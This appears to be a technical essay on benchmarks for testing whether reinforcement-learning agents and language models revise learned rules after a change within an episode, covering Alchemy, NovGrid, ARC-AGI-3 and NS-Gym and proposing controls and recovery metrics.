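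Better evidence would require testing many agents, because a correlation between two abilities is measured across agents, and running more episodes per agent doesn't enlarge that sample. Each agent would take a fixed-rule test and a test in which the rules change, and only its behaviour after the change would count towards the second score. The correlation would have to hold among agents of similar general ability and predict the results of agents not used to estimate it. Evidence from one kind of change, such as tools that break, might not apply to another, such as opponents that switch strategy.

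The two tests should also end in the same task. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test of general-purpose agents, does this by giving the agent the final information at the start in one condition, and an earlier version followed by an explicit correction in the other. The target, the permitted operations and the scoring are the same. (Because the correction is announced, the agent doesn't have to notice the change for itself.)

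The two-door row shows why the matching matters. When the key breaks, the switching agent's average return falls from 0.838 to 0.496, but slow adaptation explains only part of the drop. An oracle told as soon as the key breaks would still have to walk back to the tile, and its return would be 0.631. Of the 0.342 that the switching agent loses, 0.207 comes from the longer route and 0.135 from finding out late.

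### Where the claim comes from

Two papers that Aryan and colleagues cite do not support their conclusion that "most benchmarks evaluate generalization only across episodes, not within episodes". They cite the papers as showing that agents often fail to adapt when action spaces or environmental rules change, and they draw the conclusion from that.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, changed the set of actions available to an agent from one task to the next. Their MiniGrid tasks allowed three, five or seven actions, and the agents trained for 3 million steps on each. An agent that simply kept training finished with an average return of 0.86 over the three tasks when the set of actions grew, and 0.52 when it shrank. An agent with access to all the action sets throughout reached 0.94. So agents do struggle when they lose actions, as Aryan and colleagues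 report. But every change falls between tasks, and the agents retrain after it. Pan and colleagues criticise earlier work on continual learning for assuming that an agent's actions never change, but this criticism does not address whether the change comes within an episode.

In *Causal Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2025) trained agents on an empty 11 × 11 grid and then added obstacles, such as a wall or a U-shaped barrier. An agent that hit an obstacle looked up a sequence of recovery moves that another agent had worked out earlier and carried it out without further learning. On average, agents using these moves closed about half the gap between exploring at random and retraining from scratch. This is a kind of adaptation within an episode, but the obstacles stay in place, so the agent is coping with a new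 layout under rules that never change.

The inference also has a gap. Even if both papers had broken a tool mid-episode and every agent had failed, the result would be about agents. Finding out what most benchmarks evaluate requires examining the benchmarks. Aryan and colleagues do a little of this elsewhere in their paper, where they note that MiniGrid's layout and rules stay fixed once an episode begins. But their comparison table sets their own environment beside only MiniGrid and PCGRL (a system for generating game levels), which is weak support for a claim about most benchmarks.

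Run and Ding make a more careful version of the claim. They consider average return and tests on held-out tasks useful, but argue that such results do not by themselves show whether an agent can recover after a change or reject outdated demonstrations. The two-door example supports this argument, which does not depend on how many benchmarks have fixed rules. Whether it applies to most benchmarks is a separate, empirical question that depends on how many of those in common use keep their rules constant within an episode.

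## What widely used benchmarks change, and when they change it

Kirk and colleagues offer some evidence that fixed rules are the norm. They write that almost all other benchmarks share Procgen's structure, in which a seed, an ID or a list of parameters identifies each level or task. However, their survey dates from 2021 and leaves out much of the work on agents that adapt over several attempts at a task. Individual benchmarks are also worth checking, especially those that sound like tests of adaptation.

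### Fixed games and generated levels

Atari, a collection of old console games, varies least. According to Kirk and colleagues, researchers test Atari agents on exactly the environment they trained on. Aryan and colleagues criticise most benchmarks for testing generalisation only across episodes. Atari does not test even that, because it has no new contexts to generalise to.

Some Atari games reverse a rule during play. In Ms. Pac-Man, touching a ghost is fatal until the player eats a power pill, and for a few seconds afterwards the player can eat the ghosts. But the ghosts turn blue while this lasts, and the pill works the same way in every episode, so a memoryless policy can learn to chase blue ghosts and run from the others.

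Procgen varies the layout of its levels but keeps the rules fixed. Kirk and colleagues give 200 as the standard number of training levels, which applies to the easier setting (the 500 mentioned earlier is for the harder one). In Heist, one of the 16 games, the player collects coloured keys to open locks. A new seed rearranges the maze, but a key always opens locks of its own colour.

In MiniGrid, too, a seed can move the key and the door, but the rules stay the same. A key opens doors of its own colour, lava always ends the episode with no reward, and one "forward" command moves the agent one cell (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, *NovGrid*, 2022).

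*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins et al., 2025) criticises procedural generation for this reason. It also describes more ambitious benchmarks, in which the agent has to infer the rules.

### Hidden rules that last a lifetime

Alchemy, a 3D video game from DeepMind, belongs to the second group. The player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, then drops them into a cauldron for points. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and which stones are worth most. Wang, King and colleagues (2021), in *Alchemy*, count 167,424 possible chemistries. Each one lasts for ten one-minute trials, with new stones and potions in every trial, and then the game draws another. (Wang, King and colleagues call the ten trials an episode. In the terms used here, they are a lifetime of ten episodes.)

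They compared two trained agents, V-MPO and IMPALA, with three hand-built ones:

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which updates exact beliefs about it | 284.4 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| Random heuristic, which applies potions at random until a stone reaches top value | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |

An agent that reasons well loses only about 4 points by having to work out the chemistry, but V-MPO closed less than 8% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. Alchemy is therefore a demanding test of rule identification. It doesn't test rule revision, because a red potion that has made a stone larger keeps that effect for the rest of the ten trials.

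A silent redraw after the fifth trial would change that. If the ideal observer learned of the redraw, it would start again and lose roughly another 4 points. A much larger drop in an agent's score would suggest that it was slow to notice the change or kept relying on outdated beliefs. But we would learn little about V-MPO or IMPALA, because this test is only useful for agents that rely on the rules before they change. The random heuristic would score the same with or without the redraw.

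Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent, AdA, that learns hidden rules. Their environment, XLand 2.0, generates 3D worlds in which objects react with one another. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close. The designer can hide some or all of these rules from the agent. AdA attempts the same task several times, for 10 to 40 seconds each time, and keeps its memory between attempts.

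Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 unseen tasks without further training. They scaled the scores so that 1 is what AdA earned after extra training on those tasks. AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the tasks on the first attempt and on 72% by the thirteenth. The gains were larger on the harder tasks, with the 20th-percentile score rising from 0.04 to 0.61.

AdA clearly adapts within its lifetime, but the rules stay the same throughout, so whatever it discovers in the first attempt is still true in the thirteenth. Its training therefore never rewarded it for checking whether an early discovery still held.

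XLand-MiniGrid, which Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues introduced in 2023, offers similar tasks in a grid world that runs much faster. It comes with millions of ready-made sets of rules, and an agent again keeps the same set for its whole lifetime.

### Tests that sound like tests of revision

NovGrid comes closest to testing whether an agent can revise what it has learned about the rules. Balloch and colleagues wrote 11 "novelties", or changes to MiniGrid's rules. In one, the yellow key stops opening the door and the blue key starts opening it. The agent trains under the original rules until a chosen episode, when the software installs the new rule as the grid resets. The agent gets no signal that the rule has changed.

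To demonstrate this, they trained an agent with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, for 500,000 steps in a room with two keys and one door. Its performance collapsed after the switch and took about 300,000 more steps to level off, at a lower reward than before. That would be about 1,200 episodes at the agent's pre-change average of about 250 steps each. Its network had no memory, so it could adapt only by changing its weights, and the 300,000 steps therefore measure how fast PPO retrains. The same set-up could test true rule revision in an agent whose memory survived the reset. Such an agent might try the blue key within a few steps of the yellow one failing.

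In *TAPE* (Pan, 2026), "rule shift" means that the rules differ between training and testing. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1. At every step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates each cell based on its own value and its neighbours' values. The agent wins by turning every cell to 0 within 32 steps. Pan trained agents on some of the 256 possible rules and tested them on others, but the rule does not change during an episode. The trained agents won 6% to 8% of episodes under familiar rules and 4% to 6% under new ones.

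A hand-built controller did much better, winning 27% and 20%. It starts with equal weight on every candidate rule and updates the weights after each step. If the rule changed halfway through an episode, it would probably recover too late. When a step contradicts a rule, the controller gives that rule a small weight instead of zero, so a rejected rule can regain weight. If every contradiction multiplies the weight by the same small factor, and every step contradicts either the old rule or the new one, the new rule needs as many steps in its favour as it has had against it to catch up. After a change at step 16, its weight would equal the old rule's only at step 32, when the episode ends.

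*The Othello AI Arena* (Kim, 2025) gives each program about 60 seconds to analyze an unfamiliar version of the board game Othello. The board may be larger or have blocked cells, the capture rule may be different, or the player with the fewest pieces may win. During this time, the program can look up the legal moves and simulate their results. Kim's sample program plays about 3,000 practice games. Each program must then produce a strategy for real games on the same board, under the same rules, so most of the rule identification happens before the real games begin. The strategy receives only the current board, the player and the legal moves. Without a record of earlier moves, it would have trouble detecting a change in the capture rule.

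*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tested trained agents on altered Atari games. In one version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Many of the changes made the games easier, yet the agents' scores fell sharply, while people coped well. This is strong evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts. But each change is in place from the first frame, so the agents see no evidence for the old rule during the test, and their trouble comes from what they learned in training.

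Continual World, a benchmark that Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a simulated robot arm on ten tasks in sequence, such as hammering a nail and closing a window, for a million steps each. The arm receives a label identifying the current task. One of the main measures is forgetting, or how much worse the arm gets at earlier tasks as it learns later ones. Penalising forgetting is close to the opposite of rewarding rule revision, since the old behaviour is still correct for the old task and the arm scores worse if it loses that behaviour.

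### Discovering rules level by level in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games in which the player never learns the rules or the goal except by playing. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the score for each level depends on how many actions the agent took (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

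level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that takes 100 actions when the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and any time spent on a wrong theory lowers the score.

Each game has several levels, and the later ones are clearly intended to add rules rather than overturn earlier ones. The foundation expects them to require "accumulation and integration of concepts learned earlier". LS20, one of the public games, fits this description. *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) explains that the player must make a key match a goal in shape, colour and orientation. Levels 1 and 2 require only turning the key. Level 3 adds a tile that changes its colour, and level 4 requires a change of shape as well. The tile that turns the key keeps working as before. Some of the 110 private games might break this pattern.

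An added rule can still force an agent to revise what it believes. After two levels of LS20, "turn the key the right way, then go to the goal" has worked every time. On level 3, it fails if the key's colour is wrong. Aioanei and colleagues examined four plays by a language model. The model noticed the new colour tile in all four, but in three it still walked to the goal with the wrong colour and lost a life. The game's rule had not changed, but the model's version of it was incomplete. This resembles the key that fits only the first of two doors, except that here a new tile on the board is a sign that something is different.

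Aioanei and colleagues also had AI readers review 50 plays that had stalled on a level. In 32 of them, the model continued with its approach despite evidence against it. This figure is rough because the plays were selected for having failed, and a second reading gave quite different answers to a related question. Still, it suggests that a benchmark with fixed rules can show how agents handle contradictory evidence if researchers examine the plays as well as the scores.

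Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. By September, a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100%, again with a special set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, where programs run on limited hardware without internet access, scored 72.56%.

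Much of this progress seems to come from better memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the effect of letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Its agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

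Such files work well when a confirmed rule stays true for the rest of the game. If a later level reversed a rule, the agent might still have the old rule on file as confirmed and the new one as rejected. A score of 100% on the current games shows that an agent is excellent at finding rules, but not whether it would reconsider rules it had already confirmed or rejected.

### Long games with constant rules

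NetHack and Crafter are harder to classify because so much happens in a single episode. In NetHack, a text-based game that Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues turned into an RL benchmark in 2020, the player explores a dungeon in episodes that can last tens of thousands of turns. Monsters get stronger, and the player may go blind or turn into an animal. Crafter, which Hafner introduced in 2021, is a simplified 2D game similar to Minecraft, with episodes of up to 10,000 steps. At night the view darkens and more zombies appear.

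These changes can make an earlier plan useless, but most follow from rules that stay the same in every episode. Night always falls in Crafter, for example, so an agent can learn during training how to handle it. NetHack also has rules that the player must identify in each game. It shuffles the appearances of its potions at the start, so a ruby potion might heal in one game and cause sleep in another, but all ruby potions within a game have the same effect.

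NetHack's wands are a better candidate for rule revision. A wand of digging makes holes in the floor. It has a limited number of charges, and the player usually can't see how many are left, so it works several times and then unexpectedly does nothing. This is very similar to the key that stops working, and again it doesn't matter whether we call the change a new rule or a new state.

NetHack contains some rule revision, but the score hardly measures it. An agent that wastes ten turns on an empty wand loses very little in a game of 20,000 turns, and an agent may never find a wand at all. To measure revision, a tester would have to find the moments when a wand runs out and compare what agents do next.

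### Where the claim holds, and what could be converted

| Benchmark | What varies | Hidden? | When it varies | A change that would require revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Chance events | No | During play | Alter a rule mid-game |
| Altered Atari | Rules or appearance | Partly | Between training and testing | Switch on the alteration mid-game |
| Procgen | Layout and appearance | No | Between episodes | Make a key in Heist stop working |
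| MiniGrid | Layout | Partly | Between episodes | Make a key stop working |
| Alchemy | Chemistry | Yes | Every ten trials | Redraw it after trial five |
| XLand 2.0 | Worlds, goals and rules | Sometimes | Between lifetimes | Replace a rule between attempts |
| XLand-MiniGrid | Layout, goals and rules | Yes | Between lifetimes | Replace a rule between attempts |
| NovGrid | One rule | Yes | Once, at a reset during training | Move the switch to mid-episode |
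| TAPE | Update rule | Yes | Between episodes | Replace it at a random step |
| Othello AI Arena | Board and rules | Partly | Between boards | Change how captures work mid-game |
| Continual World | Task | No | Every million training steps | Change the task mid-episode, unlabelled |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games, with additions at each level | Yes | Between games and levels | Reverse an earlier rule on a later level |
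| NetHack | Dungeon and item appearances | Partly | Between games | Reshuffle the potions mid-game |
| Crafter | Map | Partly | Between episodes | Change a recipe mid-episode |

None of these 14 benchmarks replaces a rule during an episode without telling the agent and then scores how well the agent responds. So the claim that common benchmarks don't measure rule revision holds for all 14, with some reservations about NovGrid, NetHack and ARC-AGI-3. The broader claim that benchmarks test generalisation only across episodes is too strong, because Alchemy, the XLand environments, TAPE and ARC-AGI-3 all require agents to discover hidden rules as they act, and AdA's improvement over 13 attempts is clearly adaptation.

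Adding a schedule of changes is easiest where the software stores the rules as data. In TAPE, the tester could replace one rule number with another at any step. But if agents win fewer than one episode in ten before the change, it can't lower their win rate by much. The change may also make some goals unreachable. Pan found that even a planner that knew the rule won only 18.7% of the time within its computing budget. A smaller version with 16 cells and 16 steps would be safer, because Pan found it solvable under every rule tested.

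Agents now play ARC-AGI-3 well enough for a rule change to show whether they adapt, but adding one would take a lot of work. People design the games by hand, and ten people try each game to set the human baseline. A level that reversed an earlier rule would need a new baseline because people would also take longer on it.

XLand-MiniGrid looks like the best candidate because it has a huge supply of rules, runs fast, and already lets agents keep their memory between attempts. A tester could wait until an agent was solving a task reliably, replace one rule that its solution depended on, and count the steps until the agent recovered. MiniGrid would need a little more programming, and Aryan and colleagues have already done some of it with their failing key.

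## Tests that change the rules during an episode, and how to score them

The failing key comes from AbideGym, a wrapper that Aryan and colleagues designed for Door Key. A wrapper is a layer of software that sits between an agent and an existing environment and can alter the environment as the agent acts. This one counts the steps since the agent last moved and responds in stages:

1. While the count is low, the agent plays ordinary Door Key.
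2. Once the count exceeds half of a set threshold, a warning phase begins. (The paper doesn't specify whether the agent can perceive the warning.)
3. Once the count exceeds the full threshold, the orange tile replaces the key as the way to unlock the door.
4. If the agent stays still past a second, longer threshold, the grid grows, for example from 4 × 4 cells to 6 × 6. New walls may appear, and the agent goes back to the start.

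Aryan and colleagues give several reasons for tying the change to the agent's behaviour. It makes the changes reproducible, since the same behaviour always produces the same change, and it penalises hesitation. It also gives a struggling agent a new problem instead of an easier version of the old one, which they hope will discourage memorised solutions. They call the dead key a "causal break" because the agent has learned that holding the key lets it open the door, and the environment cuts that link.

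The trigger makes agents hard to compare, though, because only agents that stand still long enough face the dead key. Aryan and colleagues count an agent stuck in a loop as inactive, but if the loop involves walking, every step resets the counter.

The trigger also selects the wrong agents. An agent that stands still for a long time has often not worked out what the key is for, so it has no rule to abandon. Even a competent agent that pauses has not yet used the key in that episode, because there is only one door and the key no longer matters once the door is open. Its memory therefore contains no evidence for the key rule, and any reliance on keys comes from training. An agent could also learn to wait on purpose if the tile tends to appear closer than the key. Aryan and colleagues expect the best agents to choose between key and tile according to distance, which would make the change an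 extra option for those agents.

Psychologists have long used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards by colour, shape or number and have to infer the correct rule from feedback. In the version that *The Prominent Deck B Phenomenon in Schizophrenia* describes, the rule switches without notice after ten correct matches in a row, so everyone who faces a switch has already relied on the old rule.

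In AbideGym, the orange tile and the flag reveal the change. Enlarging the grid also makes the task harder for reasons unrelated to the rule, since even an oracle would need more steps. If an agent's score fell after both changes, the tester couldn't tell whether the agent had trouble with the key or with the new walls.

Aryan and colleagues report no experiments. Their timeline of an agent moving from the key to the tile is an idealised drawing, so the paper gives no evidence that ordinary agents fail the test or that better ones pass. Most of the design faults look easy to fix. A tester could show the tile from the start, hide the flag, leave the grid unchanged and break the key only after the agent has used it.

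### NS-Gym

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a more general toolkit. It wraps standard RL environments, including CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), simulated robots and several grid worlds. The tester picks a parameter, such as gravity, the mass of the pole or the chance of slipping on ice. A *scheduler* determines when the parameter changes, which can be at every step, periodically, at random or at chosen steps. A separate *update function* determines how it changes, for example by a fixed amount or as a random walk.

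The tester also chooses what the agent is told about the change. The agent may get nothing, a flag that marks the change, or the flag and the size of the change. Agents that plan ahead can also receive a model of the environment. If the agent is told the size of the change, this model reflects the current parameters but never future changes.

Keplinger and colleagues tested six methods. In one of their grid worlds, FrozenLake, the agent crosses a slippery lake and earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is its success rate. At first, each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7. After the agent's first decision, that probability changes to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. These are the success rates without any notice:

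| Method | Changes to 0.4 | Changes to 0.6 | Changes to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RATS, which plans for the worst case | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| ADA-MCTS, which learns about the change as it acts | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| DDQN, a policy trained before the change | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| PA-MCTS, which mixes search with an old policy (best of three settings) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| MCTS, which searches with the old model | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
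| AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained network | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The method that learns about the change scores best only on the most slippery lake, where its lead over RATS is small compared with the margin of error. It also does worse as the lake gets less slippery, which would be odd if its score mainly reflected how well it adapts. RATS does well by being cautious from the start. These scores can help someone choose a method for a lake that might change, but they don't show which agents revise their beliefs.

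Notice of the change had mixed effects. Keplinger and colleagues conclude that it generally helps, sometimes by a large margin. On Bridge, another slippery grid world, notice raised RATS's average reward from −0.98 to 0.34 when the probability changed to 0.4. But when the probability changed to 0.8 on FrozenLake, DDQN's success rate was 0.91 without notice and 0.53 with it. With notice, DDQN had 0.4 seconds to collect new data and retrain, and this brief retraining may have damaged a policy that was already good.

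The main limitation for our purposes is that the change comes too early. In these single-change experiments, the agent acts only once before the change, so its memory contains almost no outdated evidence. Instead, the model or policy it learned in training is out of date. The score also covers the whole episode, so it doesn't show how quickly the agent recovered. Both limitations come from how the experiments were set up, and a tester could use the toolkit to schedule the change for step 50 and record the reward at each step.

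### Choosing the change

A change is only worth testing if ignoring it is costly. Keplinger and colleagues express the cost as a regret. If J₁ is the expected return under the new rules, π₀* the best policy for the old rules and π₁* the best policy for the new ones, the regret is

J₁(π₁*) − J₁(π₀*).

In the seven-cell row, if the tile rule holds from the start, this difference is 0.928 − 0 = 0.928, because an agent that only uses the key never gets out. In larger environments π₁* is usually unknown, so NS-Gym instead compares the returns of old policies before and after the change. This can mislead, since a more slippery lake lowers the return of every policy, including the best one. It's safer to use an environment small enough for the tester to compute π₁*.

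AbideGym's growing grid illustrates why the tester should change one thing at a time. The surrounding tasks should also stay comparable. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested agents on streams of tasks with one to three changes. In streams with two changes, the average score on the first four affected tasks was 55.94 after the first change and 62.15 after the second. The second change may simply have been easier, since the tasks and the content of the changes differed, so the higher score does not establish that the agents got better at adapting.

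### Choosing the moment

If the change always comes at the same step, an agent can learn the schedule. NS-Gym's observations include the number of steps since the episode began, and AbideGym's exposed state also includes a step counter. Even a memoryless policy could then use the step count to switch to the tile on time.

Changing the rule only after the agent succeeds has a similar weakness. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) adapted the card-sorting test for language models and changed the rule without warning after five correct answers in a row. A model that had learned this pattern could start trying other rules after its fifth correct answer, before it had any evidence of a change.

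Combining the two approaches avoids both problems. Suppose the tester waits until the agent has opened three doors with the key, and from then on breaks the key with probability 1/20 before each step. The change comes 20 steps later on average, but the chance that the key breaks next is the same no matter how long it has lasted. If the tester instead picked one of the next 39 steps with equal probability, the average delay would also be 20 steps, but after 38 steps with a working key, an agent could predict that it would break on the next one.

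Changes can also come too often. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to merge into simulated traffic whose density and aggressiveness changed at random. In the main setting, the traffic switched with probability 0.5 at every step, so each kind of traffic lasted two steps on average. This gives an agent little time to form a belief about the traffic before that belief becomes outdated, and its recovery from one change overlaps with the next. The setting may still be a reasonable test of safe driving in erratic traffic.

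Tomashevskiy gave every method the same sequence of switches for a given random seed, so no method got an easier sequence by luck. A tester who changes the rules only after an agent has opened three doors can't match the sequences exactly, because agents will reach the third door at different times, but can still use the same random delay for each agent. Some agents may never open a third door. The results should include how many, because the remaining agents are a selected group.

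### How much to reveal

A silent change tests whether the agent notices, works out the new rule and acts on it. Announcing the change removes some of these steps. With the same change points, a tester could run three versions:

- **Silent:** nothing marks the change.
- **Flagged:** a signal tells the agent that something has changed.
- **Told:** the agent learns the new rule.

The gain from the first version to the second measures how much performance the agent loses by having to detect the change, and the gain from the second to the third measures how much it loses by having to find the new rule. The comparison works only if the agent can interpret the signals, so training should include them.

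A silent change must still leave evidence. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, define a change as *dormant* under a policy π if the agent's experience has the same distribution with or without it:

P(trajectory | old rules, π) = P(trajectory | new rules, π).

A robot that rarely uses one of its joints, for example, may not notice that the joint has weakened. Its ordinary movements will not reveal the fault, so it has to test the joint on purpose. In the row of cells, if the key breaks while the agent is walking between doors, the change is dormant until the next toggle. A test could deliberately include dormant changes to see whether agents check their tools, but then checking has to be possible and worthwhile. In other tests, the tester should start measuring recovery from the first step at which the agent could have detected the change.

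The tester can also calculate how much evidence the agent needs. Three failed toggles were enough in the earlier example, where a working key jammed one time in ten. If a working key jams half the time, each failure only doubles the odds that the key is broken, and an agent that starts with a 5% belief needs nine failures to reach 95%. If only eight steps remain in the episode, the agent can't reach 95% even with perfect reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues deliberately vary how much evidence each answer gives. In some versions of their test, a card can match another on several attributes at once, so the agent can't tell from a correct answer which rule is in force.

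### Bringing an old rule back

If every change is permanent, an agent can do well by discarding everything it learned before. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (Yang, 2026) shows that this can depend on the size of the change. Yang trained an agent to make a simulated robot walk, then doubled gravity and continued training. One version of the agent kept all its old training data, and another discarded most of it. Well after the change, the version that discarded data had an average return of 459, compared with 256 for the version that kept it. When gravity was only 1.5 times as strong, the version that kept its data did better, recovering to about 900 while the other levelled off at about 716. A tester who tried only doubled gravity would have concluded that discarding old data is better.

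Run and Ding therefore recommend that any claim about an agent's memory rest on two cases, one where the agent should discard old evidence and one where it should recover it. The simplest way to create both is to bring the first rule back, so that the key works, then the tile, then the key again. An agent that follows only recent evidence will cope with the first change, but after the second it will have to rediscover that the key works. An agent that remembers both rules only has to work out which one applies.

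*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests language models on scheduling meetings and similar tasks while changing which tools are reliable. The models have three groups of interchangeable tools, A, B and C, and only one group is reliable at a time. A is reliable for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. Ye then copies the session and continues it in three ways: A becomes reliable again, C becomes reliable for the first time, or B stays reliable. Because the three continuations share their first 40 turns, any systematic difference between them comes from what happens afterwards.

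### Controls

The continuation in which B stays reliable is a control for interpreting Ye's results. GPT-5.5 made 52% of its tool calls to the reliable group both after the switch back to A and when B stayed reliable, so the low figure after the switch does not by itself show a failure to adapt. GPT-5.5 tends to call several groups at once whether or not anything has changed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 53% of its calls to the reliable group after the switch and 86% without one, so the change does seem to matter for that model.

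A test of rule revision needs at least four controls:

| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Episodes with no change | Whether the agent abandons rules that still hold |
| An oracle | How much of the loss no agent could avoid |
| A memoryless agent | Whether the agent needs its history at all |
| The same agent with its memory wiped at the change point | How well it would do without stale evidence |

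Episodes with no rule change, which Wang and colleagues also use, should be common enough that an agent can't assume a change is coming. If the memoryless agent does nearly as well as the oracle, either the observation reveals the change or the same behavior works under both rules.

"Oracle" can mean two things. Yang uses one that knows when the change happens but not what the new physics are, which helps diagnose an agent by separating how well it responds to a change from how well it detects one. The oracle in the key-and-tile row knows the rule itself and sets the standard for measuring recovery.

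### Measuring recovery

Let τ be the change point, rₜ the agent's reward at step t, and r*ₜ the reward of an oracle that knows the current rule. Run and Ding discuss four measures, simplified below.

**Return after the change** adds up the reward over the next K steps:

G(K) = r_τ + r_(τ+1) + … + r_(τ+K−1)

**Recovery time** is the smallest number of steps k after which the agent earns at least a fraction α of what the oracle earns, averaged over a window of w steps:

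(r_(τ+k) + … + r_(τ+k+w−1)) ÷ w ≥ α × (r*_(τ+k) + … + r*_(τ+k+w−1)) ÷ w

**Dynamic regret** is the total shortfall from the oracle, which switches policy whenever the rules change:

D = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + … + (r*_T − r_T)

**Stale-evidence loss** compares the agent with a copy that doesn't have the outdated evidence. With a wiped memory as the control, it is

L = G_wiped(K) − G_kept(K).

One number isn't enough to score these tests, because agents that respond differently to a rule change can earn the same total reward. In a 200-step episode where the rule changes after step 100, the oracle earns 1.0 at every step, and the following three agents each earn 150 in total. The *dropping agent* earns 1.0 per step before the change and 0.5 after it. The *steady agent* earns 0.75 per step throughout. The *recovering agent* earns 1.0 per step before the change, nothing for the next 50 steps,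 and 1.0 again until the end.

| Measure | Dropping agent | Steady agent | Recovering agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Dynamic regret, whole episode | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Return in the 100 steps after the change | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| Recovery time (α = 0.9, w = 1) | Never | Never | 50 steps |

Average reward can't distinguish the three agents, and neither can dynamic regret over the whole episode, although Run and Ding describe it as often more diagnostic. Dynamic regret, as defined here, is the oracle's total reward minus the agent's, so it ranks agents compared against the same oracle exactly as average reward does. It is more useful for comparing environments in which different rewards are attainable, or when the tester splits it at the change point. For example, the regret after the change is 50 for the dropping agent and 25 for the steady one.

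Return after the change separates the steady agent from the other two, but it does not separate those two from each other, because they differ only in recovery time. This return also depends heavily on K. Over the first 100 steps after the change, the steady agent beats the recovering agent 75 to 50. If the episode continued, they would tie at 150 after 200 steps, and the recovering agent would lead 250 to 225 after 300.

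In real experiments too, the choice of scoring window can change which agent comes out ahead. In Yang's test with doubled gravity, a third version of the agent rebuilt its model of the robot's movements from scratch after the change. Over the first 30,000 frames it averaged 171, compared with 268 for the version that carried on with all its data. Over the next 60,000 frames it averaged 441, compared with 256. Yang reports both windows, which is better than picking one.

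The size of the initial drop is a poor substitute for either measure. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* found that groups of environments with similar drops could differ in how much of the loss remained several tasks later. But even a brief drop can matter a great deal if it involves crashes instead of lost points. An agent that recovers within a second may already have hit another car, so Tomashevskiy counts safety violations in short windows after each change.

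### Problems with recovery time

Recovery time is the most intuitive of these measures and the easiest to get wrong. Some agents never recover, and leaving them out would make a bad method look fast. It's better to report the share of agents that recovered by the end of the episode along with the median recovery time, counting those that didn't recover as slower than any that did when computing the median. An agent that still earns 95% of the oracle's reward after the change has a recovery time of zero, although it may not have detected the change. When rewards are noisy, measuring over a short window can count a lucky streak as a recovery.

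The formula also fails when rewards are negative. In CliffWalking, one of NS-Gym's grid worlds, each ordinary step gives a reward of −1. If the oracle averages −1 per step and α is 0.9, the agent has to average at least −0.9, which is better than the oracle. A fixed margin, such as "within 0.1 of the oracle", avoids this.

In tasks like Door Key, the only reward comes at the end, so there is no reward curve to measure. One solution is to give the agent a long corridor of doors and a small reward for each door it opens. Another is to score actions instead of rewards. Haznitrama and colleagues give each completed rule a score of 5 ÷ g, where g is the number of guesses the model needed to reach five correct answers in a row. A model that needs eight guesses scores 0.625. They also measure how often a model returns to a rule that feedback has already ruled out:

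perseverative responses = (turns on which the model uses a rule already ruled out) ÷ (turns on which at least one rule has been ruled out)

This formula doesn't penalise the first mistake after a change, because the agent has not yet seen evidence against the old rule. *The Negative Impact of Noise on Adolescents’ Executive Function*, which gave the card-sorting test to teenagers, doesn't penalise that mistake either. In the row of cells, the first failed toggle shows the agent that the key no longer works, and only later failures suggest that it is sticking to the old rule.

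### Separating the causes of a loss

The controls make it possible to divide an agent's loss into three parts. If each G is the return from the same set of layouts, then

G_no change − G_kept = (G_no change − G_oracle) + (G_oracle − G_wiped) + (G_wiped − G_kept).

The first part is unavoidable, because the new rule may make the task harder. The second is the loss from having to find the new rule, even with no stale evidence in memory. The third is the stale-evidence loss.

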